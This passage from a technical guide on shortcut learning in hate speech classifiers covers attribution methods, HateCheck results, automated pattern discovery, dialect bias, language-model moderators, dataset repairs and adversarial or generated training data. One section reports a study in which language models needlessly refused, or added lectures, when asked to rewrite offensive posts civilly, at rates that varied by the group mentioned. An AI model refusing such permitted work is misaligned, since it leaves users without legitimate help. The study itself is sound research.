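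| "Commentator" but not "football" | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing either word alone lowers the score by only 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.80. Occluding one word at a time therefore makes each seem unimportant. Filtered datasets contain many words that occur together in this way.

SHAP, named after the Shapley value in game theory, handles this case better. It averages a word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be added to the text. "Football" raises the score by 0.75 if it is added first and by 0.05 if it is added second, which averages to 0.40. "Commentator" also gets 0.40, and the two shares add up to the full 0.80. Computing the exact average is slow because a 20-word tweet has more than a million subsets of words, so the software estimates it from a sample.

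Integrated gradients starts from a blank input x′, such as a row of padding symbols, and moves towards the actual post x in small steps. It adds up how sensitive the score f is to each input value i along the way:

attribution of i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂x_i dα

A language model represents each word by many numbers, so the method sums the attributions for those numbers to give one figure per word. These figures add up to the difference between the classifier's score for the post and its score for the blank. The method needs access to the classifier's internal calculations, which commercial services do not provide.

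All three methods can show that a classifier's score for a post is sensitive to a neutral word, but not that the word is a shortcut, because the correct label can depend on an identity term. In a claim that Jews control the media, "Jews" would get a high attribution both from a classifier that interpreted the sentence correctly and from one that flags every mention of Jews. Deletion also leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, which alone may change the score. Results from integrated gradients depend on the choice of blank. Attributions averaged over many posts are a good way to find suspicious words, which a team can then test in complete sentences.

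### Functional tests

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 functional tests for English hate speech, each a set of short texts that checks one specific ability. It draws on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain different kinds of hateful text. The other eleven contain harmless texts that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word.

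Most texts come from templates into which the researchers inserted the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each text, and at least four of the five agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. After the researchers removed the doubtful cases and others from the same templates, 3,728 texts remained.

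They tested two BERT classifiers, one trained on the Davidson tweets and one on Founta's, and two commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests.

| Test | Correct label | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate using a slur | Hateful | 60 | 41 | 66 | 50 |
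| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
| Implicit hate | Hateful | 71 | 61 | 85 | 0 |
| Neutral statements naming a group | Harmless | 21 | 59 | 84 | 100 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Harmless | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| Harmless swearing | Harmless | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| All 29 tests | | 63 | 60 | 77 | 33 |

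SiftNinja's high scores on harmless texts mean little, since it recognised only 9% of the hateful ones. The overall scores can also mislead. Hateful texts make up 69% of HateCheck, so a program that labelled every text hateful would score higher overall than both BERT classifiers.

The BERT classifiers had macro F1 scores of about 70 on their own held-out tweets, which did not reveal these failures. Both handled swearing well, so they were not simply reacting to rude words. But when a sentence used hateful words and reversed their meaning, they mostly still labeled it hateful. The classifier trained on the Davidson tweets also flagged 79% of neutral statements such as "We are a group of" followed by a group's name.

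The two classifiers had the same architecture, so their results also show how much depends on training data. The Davidson classifier correctly classified 17 of 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word, and the Founta classifier none. The Davidson classifier was right on only 35% of the texts about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups, probably because the Davidson labellers had tended to label sexist tweets as offensive rather than hateful.

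Passing a functional test is weaker evidence than failing one. Röttger and colleagues stress that a good result shows only the absence of one particular weakness. The test texts average nine words and lack surrounding conversation and platform slang. They have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. A team working in another language may have to write its own test for reclaimed slurs.

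Large language models have improved on HateCheck. In 2025 Melis and colleagues found that Llama-3 misclassified only 8% of the neutral statements about groups, but 71% of the reclaimed slurs and 94% of the counter speech that quotes hate. In September 2026 Wang and Song tested four newer models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts, ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. The weakest of the four classified 84% of the quoted-hate test correctly.

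Wang and Song then used 421 of the templates to test whether the group's name affected the models' answers. Each template has seven versions that differ only in the group named, so any difference in the answers must come from the name. They calculated each group's excess error, which is its error rate minus the average for the other six groups on the same templates. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" personal dislike, but called the version about trans people hate speech.

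Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt did not reliably close the gap, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess error for immigrants, whom the definition does not name, rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Wang and Song also compared the models' stated reasons. For 22 of the 30 templates on which Hy4 missed hate against women, its stated reason was that the statement was personal or did not target a group, but it cited protected status for another group. These reasons suggest where the problem lies, but they may not be what produced the answers.

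### Editing out a pattern

HateCheck covers the weaknesses its makers thought of. The six-step method in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead uses a language model to look for unknown shortcuts in a dataset, then edits the texts to see whether a classifier relies on them.

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any text, such as "contains 'no', 'not' or 'never'".
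2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description, and GPT-4o corrects it where necessary. The software then merges patterns that are nearly the same.
3. The software tests each pattern for a link to each label on 70% of a 5,000-text sample. It uses Fisher's exact test and corrects for the number of tests. The odds of the label must also be at least 1.5 times higher when the pattern is present. Patterns that pass must pass again on the other 30%, and the best ten go forward.
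4. The software screens the classifier on counter-examples, texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier gives them the linked label more often than it does when the pattern is absent, the pattern stays. This is the same comparison as the football example above.
5. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern with as few changes as possible while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still holds.
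6. A paired t-test compares the classifier's probability for the linked label before and after each edit. The pattern counts as verified if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and significant at the 1% level.

Steps 5 and 6 make this a stronger test than attribution. The edited texts are complete sentences and their correct labels stay the same, so a large change in the score suggests a fault in the classifier. Comparing each text with its own edited copy also avoids the differences between texts that complicated the football example.

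Ravuru and Srivastava first tried it on MNLI, where, as in SNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another. They verified 9 of the 10 patterns on BERT and 6 on RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. Three patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, even though both had trained on the same data. Researchers already knew about the most reliable patterns. For example, both models were more likely to answer "implies" when the sentences shared words, and removing that overlap lowered the probability of that answer by 11 to 15 points.

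The test did not confirm that the classifiers used the pattern most strongly linked to its label in the data, which was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Only 27 edited pairs were available, so the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The average fall was 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that passed. A pattern that the test does not confirm may therefore still be a shortcut, especially if it is rare.

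On two sets of film reviews, the method verified none of the patterns, which were lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Removing them changed the probability by less than 1 point on average. This makes sense because an edit that keeps the label has to replace "excellent" with other praise, which BERT recognised. The equivalent edit for hate speech would replace a slur with another hateful expression. If the classifier's score then fell sharply, it would be relying on the slur rather than the post's meaning.

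The result closest to hate speech comes from CivilComments, reader comments labelled toxic or not. GPT-4o proposed 1,695 patterns, and the ten best all passed on both BERT and RoBERTa. These are some of the average falls in BERT's probability for "toxic":

| Pattern removed | Fall, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 67 |
| Sexual orientation terms | 49 |
| Religious words | 43 |
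| Frequent use of "you" | 40 |
| Interjections | 24 |

Six of the ten patterns contain identity terms, which cover six of the eight groups annotated in the dataset, although the method never used those annotations. The ten single words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none of the groups. Looking at combinations of words therefore revealed a problem that ranking single words had missed.

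It is less certain how large the falls were than that they occurred. When a comment contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so each figure is an upper limit for its own pattern. When the edits removed one pattern at a time, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT. An automatic rewrite may also make a comment calmer in ways unrelated to the pattern. A useful control would be to have the same model rewrite comments but keep the pattern, then subtract any change in score from the measured fall. A human reviewer found that 49 of 50 edited CivilComments texts kept their correct label, so faulty edits probably do not explain the results.

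A full run on MNLI cost less than $10 in language model fees. The method's main limit is that code must be able to check each pattern. It can find a list of football words or an unusual length, but it will probably miss an author's style or a topic that no short list captures. It also provides groups of posts for retraining a classifier, a repair covered in the next section.

### Who bears the errors

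Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, examined how shortcuts affect speakers of African-American English. They trained simple word-based classifiers on five Twitter datasets and applied them to tweets that had not been selected for abuse. They chose these tweets using a model of the wording typical of different populations, which other researchers had built by matching tweet locations with census data. This gave them 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in language associated with Black Americans ("Black-aligned") and 14.5 million by users whose language was associated with white Americans ("white-aligned").

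| Training data | Predicted class | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Davidson 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

To see whether particular words explained the gap, they compared only tweets that contained the same word. For the form of the n-word that ends in "-a", the gaps mostly narrowed, and some reversed. The Founta classifier classified 91% of the Black-aligned tweets with that word as hate speech, and 93% of the white-aligned ones. For a common sexist insult, the figures were 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones, a wider relative gap than when all tweets were compared.

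A classifier that treats two groups alike when they use the same word can still treat them very differently overall if one group uses the word more often. The "-a" form occurs in about 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. At the rates above, it contributes about 2 points of the Founta classifier's 11.1% for Black-aligned tweets and about 0.1 points of its 6.1% for white-aligned ones. This word, which Black speakers typically use without hostility, accounts for roughly two-fifths of the gap.

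Keyword filters probably contribute to this. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber point out that some of the Hatebase terms used to collect the 2017 tweets are common in African-American English, and that people on Twitter used these far more often than the other terms. Tweets in that dialect were therefore overrepresented among the matches, and were often labeled "offensive".

The study has no human labels for the tweets it tested, so it cannot count false alarms directly. Some of the gap could reflect real differences in how often people were abusive, and the model that identified the dialect may itself have relied on words that the classifiers treat as abusive. However, the researchers expected more racist abuse in the white-aligned tweets, so real differences are unlikely to explain the gaps in predicted hate speech.

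### Language models as moderators

Perspective is being retired, and platforms are turning to language models that apply a policy written in plain language. These models need no keyword-filtered training set, but the enormous amount of other text they learned from has correlations of its own. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that models can link a sentence pattern to a topic so strongly that they answer "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

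Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested nine systems on reclaimed slurs, using 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems were four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), four built for moderation (Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), and Perspective.

The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority, with Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30 over all posts. Nearly every system did worse than chance on the n-word. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would be about 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, though its makers designed it for chatbot requests, not social media.

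Part of the disagreement comes from the set-up. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt left this out. A longer prompt included it, along with definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. With the longer prompt, or an equivalent change to the policy text, F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. Chance and Chang argue that definitions mostly change how models justify their decisions, but they also improved the decisions of half of the eight systems here. Moderators on real platforms often don't know who the author is, so the basic prompt may be closer to actual conditions.

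The general models in that audit date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones do much better on HateCheck but show a milder form of the same weakness. In Wang and Song's test, GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 13 harmless texts about Black people, and 8 of them used reclaimed slurs.

Models can also react to hateful wording when their task is to remove it. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful and offensive posts in a civil form while keeping the meaning. The models refused, or added a lecture, in 3% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. For each category of post, the researchers divided its share of the refusals by its share of all posts. The ratio was 1.63 for posts about nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. These figures show that refusal rates can vary with the group a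 post mentions, but they do not measure moderation errors, since refusing to rewrite a post is different from classifying it.

Only about 20% to 60% of the refused posts contained a swear word, from which Im and colleagues conclude that swear words matter less than overall toxicity. To support that conclusion, they would also need to compare those percentages with how common swear words were among all the posts. Their most telling result is that the refusal rate fell from 11.8% to 1.1% when they translated the English posts into Chinese, had them rewritten in Chinese and translated the results back. The meaning stayed roughly the same, so most of the refusals must have depended on the language in which the model read the post.

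A team that uses a commercial language model cannot count words in the model's training data or calculate its gradients, but it can run any test that needs only inputs and outputs. It can swap the names of groups, compare errors on posts with and without slurs, and reword a post without changing its meaning. To test reclaimed slurs and dialect, the team should use posts from its own platform, labeled by members of the communities concerned.

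## Repairing a filtered dataset and writing new examples

A team that inherits a filtered dataset and cannot collect it again can still add posts, hide words, change how the classifier trains, or write new examples. Only newly written examples can substitute for the hateful posts that the search missed. Most of these repairs reduce false alarms but make the classifier miss more hate, or the reverse, so a team should measure both kinds of error before and after a repair.

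### Adding harmless posts that contain the linked words

If most of the comments that mention gay people are toxic, the simplest repair is to add harmless text that mentions them. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, did this for 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, increasing the data by 3.6%. They report that this reduced the bias without lowering the classifier's overall quality. Slides from Data Council, a conference for data engineers, give an example of the bias, in which a classifier scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82 for toxicity.

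The number of harmless posts needed depends on how often the word appears and what share of its mentions are in abusive posts. In the Warner dataset, about 205 of the 256 mentions of "Jew" (80%) are in abusive posts. Lowering that share to 14.3%, the rate of abuse in the whole dataset, would take about 1,200 more harmless posts containing the word. Labelling them would cost about $620 at the 52 cents a tweet that Rahman and colleagues paid.

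A team can skip labelling new examples on topics where abuse is rare. Wiegand and colleagues judged at most 5% of random tweets about football or sport to be abusive, so a team could add random football tweets to the 2016 dataset as harmless examples with few wrong labels. However, adding such examples removes only the shortcuts that the team has noticed.

The source of the added texts matters too. If they come from encyclopedia articles, a classifier may learn that "gay" is harmless in formal prose and still flag "I'm gay" in a chat. Length can also become a cue if the added texts are much longer than the toxic ones. Posts from the same platform and period as the rest of the dataset avoid both problems.

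In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) tested a more targeted version, which looks for harmless text that the classifier gets wrong. They ran a German hate speech classifier over a million newspaper sentences, and it flagged 8,056 as hateful. Annotators read 3,227 of these, starting with the ones the classifier was surest about, and only 48 were hateful. They then added 800 of the sentences to the training data and tested the classifier on the German version of HateCheck. Accuracy on neutral statements about groups rose from 36% to 81%, but accuracy on implicit hate fell from 75% to 44%, and overall accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. Nearly all the additions were harmless, which probably made the classifier more likely to label any text harmless. A team that adds harmless posts with a linked word should therefore add some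 hateful ones too.

### Deleting or masking words

A team can hide the linked words without any work beyond retraining, either by deleting them from the training posts or by masking them, which means replacing each one with the same placeholder. Suppose a post labelled hateful reads "Typical Muslims, late again." If the team deletes the identity term, "Typical, late again" keeps its hateful label, and the classifier may learn that "typical" and "late" are signs of hate. If the team masks the term, the classifier can link the label to the placeholder instead, which never occurs in the posts it will score later.

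Ramponi and Tonelli compared the two methods on their datasets from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront. They hid either the spurious identity terms or the other spurious words, such as "people" and "streets", then trained BERT on each platform and tested it on the other three. The table shows averages over the 12 cross-platform tests. The last column covers only harmless test posts that mention an identity.

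| Change to the training data | Macro F1 | Harmless identity posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Identity terms deleted | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Identity terms masked | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Other spurious words deleted | 63.9 | 25.6% |
| Other spurious words masked | 63.9 | 23.2% |
| Only the most ambiguous third of posts kept | 62.8 | 26.0% |

Masking identity terms halved the false alarms and lowered F1 by two points. The classifier trained on Founta's tweets and tested on Stormfront had the largest drop in false alarms, from 40% of the harmless identity posts to 12%, but its F1 fell from 67.7 to 63.1. Some loss makes sense, because the classifier learns less about who is under attack.

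Hiding the other words barely helped on average. Ramponi and Tonelli conclude that better performance on other platforms requires changing the model as well as the data. Their word list came from an average over four platforms, so a team that masks the cues from its own list might do better. However, neighbouring words would probably still reveal the topic.

Deleting slurs is a worse idea, because they are real evidence of hate. Without its slur, a hateful post about new neighbours may read "they moved in next door", and its label would then teach the classifier that a harmless sentence is hateful. The team should always delete a hashtag that supplied the label, though, because the classifier could predict the label from the hashtag alone.

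### Changing how the classifier trains

Reweighting keeps every post but changes how much each one counts. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 training posts are hateful, and that 100 posts mention football, 80 of them hateful. If the word and the label were unrelated, only 30 of the 100 would be hateful. Giving each hateful football post a weight of 30 ÷ 80, or 0.375, and each harmless one a weight of 70 ÷ 20, or 3.5, removes the link between the word and the label. But the 20 harmless football posts now count as much as 70, and a mislabelled one counts 3.5 times. Serrano and colleagues found that reweighting can also strengthen links between word pairs and labels.

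Some methods, including the one in the last row of the table above, try to find the troublesome posts automatically. Ramponi and Tonelli kept only the third of the posts on which the classifier's answer changed most during training, and the result was worse on both measures. They note that this agrees with Zhou and colleagues (2021), who got mixed results from such filtering on Founta's tweets. This kind of filter cannot distinguish a post that is difficult because a shortcut fails on it from one that is difficult because its label is wrong.

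Later methods do better when they know which pattern to balance. Ravuru and Srivastava grouped training comments by whether they were toxic and whether they contained a pattern their software had found, such as religious words. They tried several ways of training on these groups and scored each on CivilComments by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of 16 groups (the toxic and the harmless comments that mention each of eight identities).

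| Training method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Retrain only the last layer on equal-sized groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Retrain the whole model on equal-sized groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Worst-group training, which focuses on the group with the most errors | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% |

Product of experts trains a weak model on the spurious patterns alone and combines its predictions with the main model's during training. The main model then gains little from learning what the weak model already predicts. The weak model is discarded after training.

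Retraining the last layer worked best and takes the least computation, because the rest of the model stays fixed and the last step is a logistic regression. BERT's average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier researchers had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with the same method, but they needed people to mark which identities each comment mentioned.

Some of this gain may have nothing to do with shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava also balanced the groups on the ten single words with the highest PMI, all of them insults, and worst-group accuracy still rose to 64.8%, or to 68.2% after their statistical checks on the words. Balanced groups contain as many toxic comments as harmless ones, so the retrained layer probably flags more comments of both kinds, which raises worst-group accuracy if the worst group is toxic. Before crediting the repair, a team should check how much lowering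 the old classifier's cut-off would improve the result.

The best method also depends on the task. On sentence inference, product of experts with extra weighting raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points on a test where the word-overlap shortcut fails, while retraining the last layer did not improve it. On CivilComments, for all eight identities, product of experts with the discovered patterns flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones.

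Training on several datasets at once is another option. Zhang, Chen and Yang fine-tuned BERT on nine hate speech datasets together, with a separate output layer for each, and average macro F1 rose from 75.3 to 84.0. A cue found in only one dataset is less useful to a model that must also fit eight others. However, the test posts were gathered in the same way as the training posts, so the gain may come more from the extra data than from the model relying less on shortcuts.

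### Writing examples that fool the classifier

In dynamic adversarial data collection, annotators try to write texts that a classifier will mislabel. Researchers add the new texts to the training data and retrain the classifier, and the annotators try again. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) started with a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 posts from 11 existing datasets. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 texts, 54% of them hateful.

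1. In the first round, annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool the model.
2. In the second, they worked from a list of known weaknesses, such as negated hate. They also wrote a minimal pair for each text, a copy with the smallest edit that changes the correct label.
3. In the third, they based their texts on real hateful posts and changed each substantially. They again wrote pairs.
4. In the fourth, each annotator also concentrated on one target group, and looked for difficult harmless examples as well as hateful ones.

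The annotators fooled the first model with 55% of their texts and the last with 28%, even though they had become better at fooling models. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%, but this overstates the general improvement because the second round targeted weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests. Vidgen and colleagues found 21 of their texts almost word for word in HateCheck, too few to matter, but the two datasets still contain similar types of text.

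New examples may have little effect on a classifier if the old data far outnumber them. Vidgen and colleagues tuned how often each round's texts appeared in training, and repeated the second round's texts 100 times. Without repetition, one of their models scored about two points lower on the third round's test. The project also needed software that let annotators query a model in real time. Annotators worked flexible hours over four months at £16 an hour.

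The German project had a smaller budget. Goldzycher and colleagues hired seven annotators for 30 hours each, and two more for the last round, to produce GAHD, a dataset of 10,996 texts. To save time, they gave annotators a different kind of help in each round after the first. The second round used machine translations of Vidgen and colleagues' English texts, the third used the newspaper sentences, and the fourth used minimal pairs for texts that were difficult for the classifier. The four rounds together raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 points on both GAHD's test set and German HateCheck. On ordinary posts from earlier German datasets, the score dropped slightly.

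They also measured what each round contributed on its own by adding 800 of its texts to the original training data. The table gives accuracy on German HateCheck.

| Added texts | Neutral statements about groups | Counter speech that quotes hate | Implicit hate | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 29% | 75% | 77% |
| Free writing | 82% | 43% | 71% | 80% |
| Translations | 4% | 32% | 98% | 78% |
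| Newspaper sentences | 81% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
| Minimal pairs | 94% | 66% | 44% | 78% |
| 800 from all four rounds | 91% | 82% | 78% | 87% |

The translations, the newspaper sentences and the minimal pairs each reduced one kind of error but increased the other. The translations were 74% hateful and made the classifier flag nearly every neutral statement as hateful. The newspaper sentences and the minimal pairs were mostly harmless and made it miss implicit hate. Only the mixture reduced both kinds of error. Its more even share of hateful texts may explain some of this advantage but cannot explain all of it, because the freely written texts were 46% hateful and helped much less.

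### What minimal pairs teach

Minimal pairs should remove topic cues, because both halves have the same topic, but whatever differs between the halves becomes a stronger cue. If an annotator turns "Women can't drive" into "Teenagers can't drive", the word "women" appears only in the sexist half. A few hundred such pairs could train a classifier to treat any mention of women as a sign of sexism.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, looked for this effect. They trained classifiers either on original posts alone or on mixtures in which edited copies replaced some of the originals. The hate speech data came from Vidgen and colleagues, and the sexism data from Samory and colleagues. They tested the classifiers on HateCheck and on tweets that contained identity terms or gendered words. The results for BERT are below, first without and then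 with the edited copies.

| Test | Macro F1 | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful or sexist texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 60 → 65 | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Sexism, tweets | 57 → 65 | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 67 → 88 | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck texts about women | 49 → 53 | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

F1 rose in all four tests, but in three of them the classifier also flagged more harmless texts. The fourth test is the least convincing because its training data came from the project whose annotators had worked on weaknesses like those HateCheck tests for. F1 can therefore rise even as a classifier becomes more likely to wrongly flag people who mention their own identity.

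Sen and colleagues then separated edits that change the identity or gender word from edits that change something else, such as adding a negation. On HateCheck, models trained only on identity and gender edits produced the most false alarms, and an equal mix of the two kinds lowered them without reducing F1. On the tweets, the ranking of the training sets was less clear. A team that commissions pairs should ask for several kinds of edit, including some that remove the hostility but keep the identity term. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators did this when they turned an attack into "It's wonderful having gay people round here".

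### Generating examples with language models

Language models can write examples far more cheaply than annotators. Zhang, Chen and Yang used GPT-3 to write harmless sentences containing an identity term, and paraphrases without a suspicious phrase such as "Trump is". They kept only sentences that passed a majority vote of classifiers. The method raised average macro F1 across their nine datasets from 84.0 to 86.4, compared with 84.6 for masking and 85.3 for deletion.

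Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked at a much larger scale in *PersonaHate*. They had GPT-4o describe the people who probably wrote hateful posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and added general character descriptions from a public collection. From 457,000 descriptions they chose 2,285 that differed as much as possible. They asked eight language models to write a short monologue in each character's voice, expressing positive or negative views about each of 34 groups. Six models then voted on whether each text was hateful, and it counted as hateful if at least four agreed. In a sample of 400 texts, the labels matched the majority of three human annotators 87% of the time. The researchers drew a balanced training set of 67,452 from the resulting 791,283 texts. Generation took about $120 in fees and 40 hours on a graphics processor, excluding labelling.

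They tested the training set on four benchmarks. People wrote the posts in HateXplain, the Davidson tweets and Measuring Hate Speech, while language models wrote those in HateBenchSet. DeBERTa-v3, a fairly small model with no earlier training on hate speech, reached an average F1 of 77.5. GPT-4o-mini, which needed only a prompt, reached 79.7, so the small model's main benefit is that it runs quickly and on a team's own computers.

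A team with an existing classifier will care more about what the generated texts add to it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report higher averages for every classifier they fine-tuned, but the results differ when the benchmarks are split by who wrote the posts.

| Classifier | F1, three human-written benchmarks | F1, machine-written benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 69.6 → 71.6 | 75.4 → 86.8 |
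| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 69.1 → 69.8 | 78.1 → 87.1 |
| Vidgen and colleagues' RoBERTa | 73.8 → 73.8 | 79.4 → 87.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 77.1 → 76.3 | 82.7 → 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 → 75.9 | 78.3 → 85.8 |

The first four classifiers had already been trained on toxic comments or hate speech. They gained about eight points on the machine-written benchmark and about half a point on the human-written ones. Only Llama, a general model, improved clearly on both. The scores on human-written posts may be slightly too high for all the classifiers, because the researchers removed posts labelled merely offensive, which are often the hardest to separate from hate. They also chose the four-vote rule using HateXplain, one of the benchmarks.

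Generated examples look more useful for topics that the old data lacks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues produced 540 examples about six newer topics, such as masks, vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and fine-tuned three classifiers on them. On a benchmark of human posts about the same topics, Llama's F1 rose from 61.0 to 76.7 and Cardiff-RoBERTa's from 61.1 to 72.7.

### Artifacts in written examples

People and models that write examples have habits, which classifiers can learn as cues. Some of Vidgen and colleagues' annotators filled in templates, changing only the group's name in "[group] are [insult]", until the researchers banned the practice. The second model did well on a random split but much worse on texts by annotators whose work it had not trained on. From then on, annotators absent from the training data wrote about half of each test set.

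With generated text, the model that wrote an example can be a confounder. In *PersonaHate*, the judges labelled 18.7% of Llama's texts hateful but only 3.6% of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini therefore wrote about 16% of the harmless texts and 4% of the hateful ones, and a classifier could learn that its style is a sign of harmlessness. The researchers balanced the training set by target group and label, which does not remove this link. Using several generators still helps. With 10,000 training examples, going from one generator to eight raised average F1 by 3.9 points. (The paper's text and tables disagree on some of these comparisons, but they agree on the direction.)

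A team can test for such artifacts in three ways. It can hold out all the texts by one writer or generator, train on the rest, and compare the score with that of a random split of the same size. It can run the word ranking separately on the written and the collected posts, because a phrase that predicts the label only in the written posts is probably a habit of the writers. And it can train a quick classifier to tell written posts from collected ones. That classifier will usually succeed, which is not a problem if both sources have the same share of hateful posts. But if a team adds 2,000 written examples that are all harmless, the style of the written posts becomes a strong cue for the harmless class.

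Readers do not reliably notice the difference. Human judges took 59% of the *PersonaHate* texts for human writing, but a classifier may pick up regularities that people overlook.

### Which repair to choose on which budget

A team with no money for labels should first remove duplicates and any hashtags used to assign the labels. It should then retrain the last layer on balanced groups, which gave the largest gain on CivilComments at almost no cost, and compare the result with using a lower cut-off. Slurs should stay in the text, but masking identity terms is worthwhile if false alarms about minorities matter more than missed hate, as they may when the classifier removes posts without human review.

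A few hundred dollars is probably best spent on having people label real posts from the same platform that contain the words at the top of the team's own list. These posts address a known shortcut directly and include both hateful and harmless uses of the words. If the platform is closed, several hundred generated examples are a reasonable substitute, provided that people check a sample of the labels and the team tests the classifier on posts written by people.

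How a team should spend a few thousand dollars depends on whether it can still collect posts from the platform. If it can, it should spend the money on active learning. At the rates in the Nigerian study, 4,000 labels would find about 1,000 hateful tweets and would cost about $2,100 at 52 cents each. Many of those tweets would contain no query word, and repairing the old posts cannot supply them. If the team cannot collect new posts, the best-supported option is a smaller version of the German project, with free writing, translations, misclassified news sentences and minimal pairs in the same training set. A project on the scale of *Learning from the Worst* makes sense only for an organisation that can pay trained annotators for months and keep a model running for them to attack.

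## Measuring accuracy on posts as they occur on a platform

A repaired classifier still needs a test that shows how well it will work on a platform. The best test set is a random sample of all posts there from a given period. Classifiers usually score far lower on such a sample than on held-out data from their own dataset. Shortcuts cause some of the drop, but even a classifier without shortcuts would score lower, because hate is much rarer on the platform than in the dataset.

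### How rarity lowers precision

Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate (the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags) and π for prevalence. Then

precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a classifier finds 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows what happens to 100,000 posts.

| Prevalence | Typical of | Hateful posts found | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | F1 |
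|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 28,000 | 3,250 | 90% | 0.85 |
| 5% | A broad lexicon search | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% | 0.58 |
| 0.7% | Random tweets, HateDay | 560 | 4,965 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 0.16% | Random Nigerian tweets | 128 | 4,992 | 2.5% | 0.05 |

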